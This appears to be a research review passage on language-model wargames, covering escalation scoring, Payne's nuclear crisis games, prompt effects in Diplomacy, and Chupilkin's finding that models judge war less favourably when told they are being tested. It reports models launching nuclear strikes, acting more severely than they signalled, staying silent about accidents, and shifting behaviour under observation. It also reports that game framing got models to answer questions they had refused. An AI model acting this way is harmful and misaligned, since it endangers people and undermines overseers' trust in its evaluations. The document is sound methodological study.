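A simulation lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. Every day, each agent writes private reasoning, then chooses up to three actions and sends any number of messages. The actions take effect at the same time and change the nations' figures by fixed amounts. A separate language model then summarizes the consequences for the next day's prompt.

The menu has 27 actions. Rivera and colleagues sort them into six categories of severity and give each category a number of points.

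| Category | Actions | Examples | Points per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 6 | Starting peace talks, trade deals, disarmament | −2 |
| Status quo | 2 | Waiting, sending a message | 0 |
| Posturing | 7 | Arming, military exercises, forming an alliance | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 6 | Trade restrictions, cyberattacks, acquiring nuclear weapons | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 4 | Blockade, invasion | 28 |
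| Nuclear escalation | 2 | Tactical strike, full nuclear attack | 60 |

Each action scores 2ˣ − 4 points, where *x* is the action's category, from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation. A nation's escalation score for a day is the sum of the points for its actions. The agents never see the categories or the points.

### What the score leaves out

Here are five invented ways for a nation to spend five days:

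| What the nation does | Calculation | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Waits every day with its army on the border | 5 × 0 | 0 |
| Settles the border dispute by message on day 1, then waits | 0 + 4 × 0 | 0 |
| Reaches the same settlement, then makes a security agreement with its former rival | 0 + 4 | 4 |
| Starts peace talks every day and gets no answer | 5 × (−2) | −10 |
| Invades on day 1, and makes 14 friendly visits and trade deals by day 5 | 28 − 14 × 2 | 0 |

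The armed standoff and the settlement both score zero, while the nation whose peace talks failed gets the best score. The menu has an action for starting peace talks but none for accepting or signing a peace, so the settlement exists only in the messages, which aren't scored. Strengthening the settlement with a security agreement makes the score worse, because such agreements count as posturing.

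The invading nation's scores also add up to zero. Rivera and colleagues graph daily scores, which would show the attack on day 1, but an average over the whole simulation would hide it.

The score doesn't reliably measure violence either, because it grows with the number of actions. In the scenario that starts without a crisis, GPT-4's agents took no violent actions but averaged 9.8 points per nation per day. Llama-2-Chat's agents averaged only 4.4, although they took about six violent actions per simulation and sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because its agents were much more active. To measure peace, a researcher would need to record separately which disputes the nations settled and how long each settlement lasted.

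### Arms races among the models of 2023

Rivera and colleagues tested five models, with one model running all eight nations in each simulation. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios: one with a neutral start, one starting after Orange has invaded Purple, and one starting after a cyberattack on Blue. The table shows average daily scores per nation in the neutral scenario and the average number of nuclear strikes by all eight nations together.

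| Model | Day 1 | Day 8 | Day 14 | Nuclear strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2 | 22.2 | 26.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 4.9 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 10.8 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues report its results separately because companies don't release such models as products.

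Scores were higher on the last day than on the first for every model in every scenario, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. GPT-4's score in the neutral scenario had fallen most of the way back to its starting level by day 14. So the results show a clear early rise and no significant de-escalation afterwards, but not a steady escalation.

Nuclear strikes made up only about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions, but because eight nations take hundreds of actions in two weeks, this amounts to roughly one strike per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use nuclear weapons in any scenario.

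Average military capacity rose for all models in all scenarios, although the agents could disarm, which would have increased their political stability and international standing. Rivera and colleagues call this an arms race. The rise alone doesn't show that nations were arming in response to each other, but some of the models' private reasoning does. In one case, GPT-3.5, playing Red, decided that Purple's new nuclear weapons threatened Red's security. It built up its forces and launched a full nuclear attack on Purple, much like the preventive wars Powell describes.

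These models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The nations also had few opportunities to reach a lasting settlement, since their goals conflicted and the experiment covered only 14 days.

### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a crisis between two nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games in all. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear warheads, and State Beta has a much larger army.

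On each turn, an agent assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intended action, which Payne calls a signal, and chooses an actual action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides choose at the same time. According to Payne, neither sees the other's signal until the turn is over, so they cannot use signals to arrange a mutual withdrawal before both have moved.

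The agents choose from a ladder of 30 options. Eight are concessions, from symbolic restraint to complete surrender. One returns all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Another 11 range from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, and the last 10 are nuclear. Payne gives each option a value from −95 (surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers), but the agents see only the names and descriptions.

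The side whose action has the higher value gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two values, with some adjustments for nuclear weapons. A lead of 5 points wins the game. Otherwise the game ends when one side surrenders, when both launch an all-out nuclear attack at the same time, or at the turn limit.

### How often agents used nuclear weapons or stepped back

In 95 percent of games, at least one side took an action that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use or higher. In 76 percent, at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, or threats to destroy cities. The next table shows how often each model reached these levels.

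| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may overstate actual use because it counts every action with a value of 450 or more, including two kinds of strategic threat in which nobody fires anything. Payne notes that agents made such threats three times before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

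Gemini deliberately chose one of the three all-out attacks. The other two, both by GPT-5.2, were accidents. The game sometimes replaces a nuclear-level action with a more severe one, and only the side responsible learns that the escalation was unintended.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited agents to consider telling the opponent about them, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. An agent could have reduced tension with a one-sentence explanation, although its opponent might not have believed it. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of conflict, but once it escalated to the nuclear level, its actions were usually more severe than it had announced.

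Published accounts differ on how often nuclear pressure led opponents to de-escalate. In the paper's main text, opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. After actions at the tactical level or higher, the figure was 18 percent. In an appendix, it is four of 28 turns at that level, or 14 percent, and the appendix does not explain the difference. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for King's College London, gives 25 percent for tactical nuclear use, which is higher than both of the paper's figures for actions at the tactical level or higher.

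Even the correct figures don't show that nuclear threats were useless, because the paper doesn't compare how often opponents stepped down after a nuclear threat with how often they did so after a conventional attack or a diplomatic protest.

De-escalation here means choosing a less severe action than before, so an agent that moves from a nuclear strike to a conventional invasion has de-escalated. No agent chose any of the eight concessions, one of which was to stop military activities and propose a ceasefire. The mildest action any agent took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which agents chose 45 times, or 6.9 percent of the time. Payne classes this as the status quo, although in a real crisis many observers would call it a significant step towards peace.

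### What the deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two groups.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action per game | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between a strategic threat and a final warning) |
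| Reached tactical use or higher | 17% | 100% |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signaled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost territory until it was beaten. With a deadline, it tended to escalate late. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the fifteenth and last turn. It reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, ordered a limited nuclear strike, and won. In another game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. An accident turned these into an all-out attack.

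The change resembles the last-round effect in simpler games, since a victim can't retaliate after the final turn. But the 40-turn games also had a known end, so that can't be the whole explanation. A nearby deadline also leaves less time to recover by other means.

The scenarios differed too. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifts in power. Some of those with a deadline threatened the agent with the overthrow of its government or an imminent nuclear attack. The prompt for the nuclear attack scenario includes a warning that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation." GPT-5.2 may have reacted to these threats as well as to the deadline.

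Payne acknowledges this problem but thinks the deadline is the main cause. He mentions earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 stayed restrained under the threat of attack. That would support his view, but none of the nine games without a deadline used that scenario. The mineral contest is better evidence, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons there even though its survival wasn't at stake, but the prompt for that contest stressed that the winner would take everything.

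The numbers are also small. GPT-5.2 won none of four games without a deadline and six of eight with one, but a gap that large would occur about 6 percent of the time even if the deadline made no difference. The change in nuclear use is clearer. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in one of four games without a deadline and all eight with one, a difference that would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. A cleaner test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

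### Six models and groups of students

People sometimes escalate in crisis exercises too, so it helps to compare them with models facing the same choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using four exercises from university courses in the United States. They covered a wildfire, the Middle East, the Arctic, and relations between the United States, China and Taiwan.

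Each group of students represented a country or organization. In each round, they chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options, which their instructors had rated for severity. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two. Six models then chose from the same menus. The table shows how often each model made exactly the same choice as the students.

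| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random choices among three to six options would match the students' choices about 17 to 33 percent of the time, so agreement in the second round was close to chance. Part of the drop occurred because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, had no second round.

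More seriously, the printed prompt asks a model for both rounds in a single answer. The students saw and discussed the results of round 1 before they chose again. If the researchers used this prompt unchanged, the models had to choose their second actions without knowing the results of the first. A single model also decided for every country in an exercise, so it had no opponent to respond to.

All six models chose significantly more severe actions in round 2. The increase was largest for Mistral and smallest for Qwen. The students' choices also became more severe, though the paper reports no significance test for them. So escalation over time isn't unique to models, and it may partly reflect how the instructors designed the exercises. If the second menu contained harsher options, for example, severity could rise without any change in attitude.

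The models explained their actions in peaceful terms throughout, but as with friendly messages in Diplomacy, the wording is weak evidence about the actions. When GPT-4o sorted the explanations by their main argument, "strategic stability and de-escalation" was the most common category for every model, covering 34 to 38 percent of explanations. That category includes deterrence and sending signals to adversaries, so an explanation for sending warships to deter a rival could fall into it.

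### Why nobody made a concession

Payne suggests two reasons his agents never made concessions. Their training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to give in, or they may have predicted that any concession would ruin their reputation.

The rules of his game offer a simpler reason. Suppose the opponent launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. The agent loses territory in proportion to the gap between that value and the value of its own action. If it returns its forces to their starting positions (0), the gap is 80. If it proposes a ceasefire (−15), the gap is 95, so it loses about a fifth more territory. The opponent doesn't have to answer the proposal, and the game can't end with both sides accepting peace. An agent that surrenders loses the game, as does one that fights until it is defeated.

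Payne describes the contest as zero-sum. Standard Diplomacy is also zero-sum, and lasting peace in it requires players to give up on winning. Payne's scenarios add further reasons not to yield. In the alliance scenario, backing down will cause allies to defect, and in the power-shift scenarios it will invite challenges around the world. An agent that takes these descriptions seriously has little reason to concede.

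But the rules and scenarios don't explain how far each model escalated. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, they reached strategic threats and the game lasted 16 turns. Each model also kept its general style whichever state it played. The lack of concessions therefore seems to come mainly from the game, but how far a crisis escalates depends heavily on the model.

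The number of violent options on the menu explains less than one might expect. Eight of Payne's 30 options are concessions, so agents choosing at random would have made about 175 concessions in roughly 650 decisions, but the models made none. Every model in the experiment by Rivera and colleagues averaged fewer points than an agent choosing three non-message actions at random each day would. That agent would average between 25 and 37 points, depending on whether it had nuclear weapons.

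The menu of actions may matter more for a model that chooses less carefully. Nuclear strikes made up about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's actions, close to their share of the menu (2 out of 27). But the model wasn't simply picking at random, because it chose other violent actions less often than chance.

Explanations based on what models learned in training are harder to test. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may lean towards escalation because research on international relations, which was probably in their training data, covers how conflicts escalate more than how they calm down. Payne thinks that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that a deadline can overcome. Even GPT-5.2's most extreme choices included attempts to spare cities. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested its explanation by changing a model's training.

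A model may also treat a simulation as a game to win. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. But all nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. The refusals suggest that the models have learned to be reluctant to recommend nuclear use, but calling the decision a game can at least get them to consider it.

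### Are extreme scenarios a fair test?

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that Payne's scenarios were too extreme to support conclusions about the real world, and that he didn't use the companies' most capable models. The first objection is right about the percentages. Nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games under these scenarios and rules, but different crises could produce a very different rate.

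Researchers may choose extreme scenarios to test whether a model stays restrained under pressure. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 looked almost too passive. A researcher who tested it only in those games would have missed how it behaved when it was about to lose. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and opponent. In such tests, a few failures under extreme conditions are informative even if those conditions are rare.

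A test of whether agents can make peace under pressure also needs to include a settlement worth accepting. Researchers could keep Payne's crises and deadlines but let either side propose a settlement that ends the game and leaves both better off than a nuclear exchange. If agents accepted it, the original rules would mostly explain the lack of concessions. If they kept fighting although they understood the offer, habits from training would be a more likely explanation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a newer work, broadens the range of choices by including scenarios about arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

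## How much of the result comes from the model, and how much from the setup?

The same model can look cautious or aggressive depending on its instructions. The clearest evidence comes from Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy harness, where smaller models kept ordering their units to hold. To get the models to play better, the researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts.

| Prompt | Example of its content | Share of Mistral-Small's orders that were holds |
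|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Simpler instructions | 58.9% |
| First | Support your own attacks first, then your allies' moves | 45.8% |
| Second | "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn" | 40.8% |
| Third | "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" | 24.1% |

Playing as France with the third prompt, Devstral-Small captured nearly twice as many supply centers as it did at baseline and won nine of ten games, up from three of ten. Chance alone would produce a difference in wins that large about 2 percent of the time.

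Only the prompt changed, in both content and tone. The first version ranked the possible actions by priority. The third added examples of support orders and an instruction to list the centers the model would capture. Moves also succeeded more often with each new version. Devstral-Small may therefore have won more because it attacked more, because it understood the game better, or both. Testing a prompt with the same advice and examples in a calm tone would help separate these explanations.

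### Why holding is a poor measure of peace

A French army in Paris may hold because Germany is about to attack, because the model defaulted to holding for lack of a plan, or because the harness turned an invalid order into a hold.

Suppose France has three armies. In one game, the first army attacks Munich, the second supports the attack and the third holds. In another game, two armies withdraw from the German border under a treaty and the third holds. In both games, a third of France's orders are holds, although France is at war in the first and making peace in the second. A better measure would count attacks on provinces that other powers own or occupy, as a share of the turns on which such an attack was possible.

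Invalid orders can also make a strong power look peaceful. Orders fail more often when the prompt is long, and the prompt gets longer as a power gains units. A power close to winning may therefore slow down because more of its orders fail, even if it is not trying to spare its neighbours.

Three changes to the prompt reduced these failures for Devstral-Small: providing a short list of legal moves, explaining support with 12 examples, and removing earlier orders. Duffy and colleagues tried the last change because orders from previous rounds tended to influence the models. A model that copies its own hold orders could stay peaceful for years through repetition alone. Researchers could rerun a peaceful game with these corrections, and if attacks became more common, some of the original peace was probably due to error.

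### A border dispute with and without a goal

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran three versions of a wargame, changing what one side was trying to achieve. Language models lead Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed nations in a military crisis over an old border dispute. Both researchers work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory.

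| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Nothing; both players set their own agendas | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
| Red received new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red received the goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons were used |

The researchers had expected escalation from the start because of the earlier results of Rivera and Payne. They suggest that escalation may come more from a game's goals than from the models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation to training data that favours coercion over de-escalation, much as Rivera and colleagues had suggested.

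League and Dawson say their games can't settle this question. They ran each version only a few times. With three runs of each, even no nuclear use in one version and nuclear use every time in another would give a p-value of 0.1. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since the players at first had no assigned goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

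The result of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues is compatible with League and Dawson's explanation, because the nations already had conflicting goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that arms races emerge even from neutral starting conditions, but "neutral" there means only that no crisis had begun.

The two explanations can also both be right. Here are invented attack rates for two models:

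| | No assigned goal | Goal of winning the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10% | 70% |
| **Model B** | 10% | 20% |

The models look the same without a goal but differ by 50 percentage points when given one. The goal triggers attacks mainly in model A, perhaps because of its training. The model's share of the result is therefore not fixed, and a researcher who tested only one model or one goal condition would miss this. Payne's games suggest a similar pattern, because his three models escalated to different degrees under the same rules.

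### When a model also decides what happens

In Diplomacy, the game engine uses fixed rules to decide what each move achieves. In an open-ended wargame, where agents can write any move they like, a language model may decide this instead.

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that this makes such games dangerous as a source of advice, because a model's text determines both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened. Matlin names five ways such games can fail. The examples in the table are invented illustrations, not Matlin's definitions.

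| Failure | How it might appear |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | An official who already favours a blockade cites the game as independent support for it |
| Adjudication opacity | A model decides that the blockade failed, and nobody can check why |
| Role collapse | Two agents playing bitter rivals both start to reason like the same helpful assistant |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | A player orders a patrol, and the adjudicating model adds an exchange of fire |
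| Failure of strategic imagination | The agents repeat familiar crises and never consider an unusual settlement |

The fourth failure would badly distort a study of peace. Suppose Red sends a patrol to the border, and the adjudicator writes that Blue's guards opened fire. Red's next prompt presents the shots as fact, so Red retaliates. The record shows Blue starting the war, although the agent playing Blue never chose to shoot. If the same model plays both nations and adjudicates, the same bias can affect every stage of the game.

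One way to check the adjudicator's effect is to give identical orders to several adjudicators, including a set of fixed rules, and compare the number of wars. A related problem arises in human wargames, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) looks to their adjudication practices for ways to improve AI judges.

Matlin concludes that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. Ordinary benchmarks can't provide such a case. Matlin does support using these games to stress-test agents that influence decisions. A single disastrous run is then useful if it exposes a weakness developers can investigate.

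Payne argues that it is worth knowing how models reason about conflict, even if nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions, because armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and decision support. He also thinks the games can refine theories of bargaining and credibility. Panda and Reddie are more cautious, and think games played only by models provide much more evidence about the models than about how humans would fight. League and Dawson agree, but argue that the way models make decisions is worth studying in itself.

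A biased model can still be useful for testing a theory if the researcher compares two conditions. If the model attacks 20 percentage points too often in both, subtracting one attack rate from the other removes the bias. This works only if the bias is the same in both conditions, and it may not be, because being tested may change how a model responds to the condition.

### What one sentence about testing does

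*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models came from 13 developer families and included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each scenario described the war using five factors, each either low or high, which made 32 combinations. Every model judged every combination ten times, with and without the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

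The sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models gave lower scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to 0.1. The models also weighted the facts differently. The table shows how much the score changed, in standard deviations and regardless of direction, when each fact went from low to high.

| Fact | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
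| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The probability of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian victims mattered most for 12 with it. This shift happened mostly because the models gave less weight to the reasons for going to war. The weight they gave to civilian victims also rose, but by so little that the increase could be due to chance.

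Tests of theory can be biased if agents recognise that they are being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether agents attack more often when a first strike is likely to succeed. If the agents give less weight to success because they recognise a test, the experiment will underestimate the effect, even though it uses the same model in both conditions.

The experiment is limited as evidence about strategy games because each answer was a single judgment with no opponent. The added sentence also mentions human values, so the models may have read it as an instruction about what to value. Chupilkin notes that the design can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". A request to score an imaginary war may look like a test even without the sentence, so the 13-point gap doesn't measure the difference between a test and real use.

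In a strategy game, awareness of being tested could have the opposite effect. A model that thinks the game is a test of skill may play to win, just as some models would consider a nuclear strike only if it were a move in a game.

### Playing a leader and repeating history

An agent may also escalate because it is playing a leader who would. Payne's two states are loosely based on the Cold War, and according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*, the state with the stronger military has a risk-tolerant leadership style. A model that takes risks when playing that state is partly acting as instructed. The role can't explain everything, since each model kept its general style when playing either state.

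The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, tests roles more directly. CSIS researchers wrote 400 multiple-choice scenarios about unnamed countries, then inserted the names of real ones and collected more than 66,000 answers. In scenarios with a choice between force and restraint, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 percent of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45 percent. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France and the United Kingdom than when advising the other countries shown.

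The answers therefore varied with both the model and the country. These models date from 2024, so the percentages are of historical interest, but swapping the countries' names is still a simple way to check whether a model responds to the situation or to a country's reputation.

Familiar settings can also lead models to repeat what they have read. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A researcher who counted that invasion as aggression would mistake recalled history for a strategic choice. League and Dawson propose starting with a scenario that matches the historical record and changing it step by step to find out when a model stops following history.

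Duffy and colleagues describe Diplomacy as resistant to memorization because it is so open-ended, and a model can't memorize a winning move for every position. But it may have read that Diplomacy players are expected to betray their allies, and that could affect its behavior in any position. The prisoner's dilemma is probably even more exposed to this problem, since textbooks discuss both its payoffs and its best-known strategies.

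Research on chess faces the same difficulty. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), which surveys that research, describes growing interest in whether a system can transfer its skill to unfamiliar settings, as well as whether it picks strong moves.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) avoids familiar games by generating new ones. The researchers checked 2,927 claims in the rulebooks of 50 games against the software that runs them, to guard against a model following the written rules while the software applies different ones. They also tested whether wording mattered by clarifying single sentences in the rules. Across 12 games, this changed only one model's bids, after a sentence about auctions was clarified.

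So not every change in wording affects play. The *GENSTRAT* edits clarified rules, while Duffy and colleagues' third prompt told the model what kind of player to be. That may be why the third prompt had a much larger effect.

A study that uses new games still needs to test several of them. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compared ten models in five games and found that their strategic ability varied substantially by game as well as by model. A model's record in one game is therefore weak evidence of its skill in another, and the same may be true of its peacefulness.

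### An experiment that separates the causes

League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of one model. Half the games would assign goals and half would let the players choose their own. Within each half, some players would pick moves from a menu and others would write them freely. This would separate the effects of the two known differences between their game and Payne's, but it wouldn't show whether other models respond in the same way. More runs of the same model would only measure that model's bias more precisely.

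A broader experiment could use a simple repeated game. Two invented nations, North and South, dispute a province that South holds. In each round, each nation either holds back or attacks, and the payoffs come from the prisoner's dilemma table. Fixed rules decide the results, an attack does not end the game, and each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. The prompt gives both agents the goal of earning as many points as possible.

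| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Neutral wording or hostile wording, with the same rules, goal and examples | The model responds to tone, because the possible gains are the same |
| 5 points or 2 points for attacking a peaceful neighbour | Temptation causes some attacks, because at 2 points it pays more to hold back against a peaceful neighbour |
| Different models in the same seat | The model matters, because its position and instructions are the same |
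| The same model as North and as South | The position or the description of the nation matters |
| A copy or a different model as the neighbour | The neighbour's conduct matters, if the difference appears only after round 1 |
| A scripted neighbour that never attacks or one that attacks from round 3 | The model responds to aggression, because everything else about the neighbour is the same |

Attacks that remain when the payoff is only 2 points could come from fear, mistakes or habits learned in training. The scripted neighbours help distinguish these causes. A model that keeps attacking a neighbour that never attacks is either exploiting it or failing to learn from its behaviour. Even if it looks peaceful in self-play, a model that holds back against the aggressor in every round is as vulnerable as GPT-4's disarmed agents were in Welfare Diplomacy.

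With four models, there are 16 ways to fill the two seats. Two wordings and two payoffs make 64 combinations, so playing each six times takes 384 games, not counting games against scripts. Each wording gets 192 games, which is enough, by the approximation used earlier, to tell a war rate of 50 percent from one of 65 percent. Each model also makes 96 opening moves under each wording, enough to tell whether it attacks first 50 percent of the time under one wording and 70 percent under the other. Opening moves are especially useful because agents make them before seeing what their neighbour does.

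Researchers could add a check for test awareness to some of the games. They could tell one group of agents that the game tests alignment with human values, tell another that it tests strategic skill, and tell a third neither. If only the first group attacked less than the third, the models would seem to be responding to the mention of human values. If the first two groups both attacked less, the models would seem to be responding to being tested.

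Researchers can get even tighter control by scripting the whole history. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* presents nine fixed rounds of a contest over an imaginary resource and lets the model choose only the tenth and last move, so every model faces the same position. The model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, and Beta can't retaliate, so fear of a nuclear attack can't explain a launch. But Alpha's weapons are already armed in round 9 of the script, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have let the crisis get that far.
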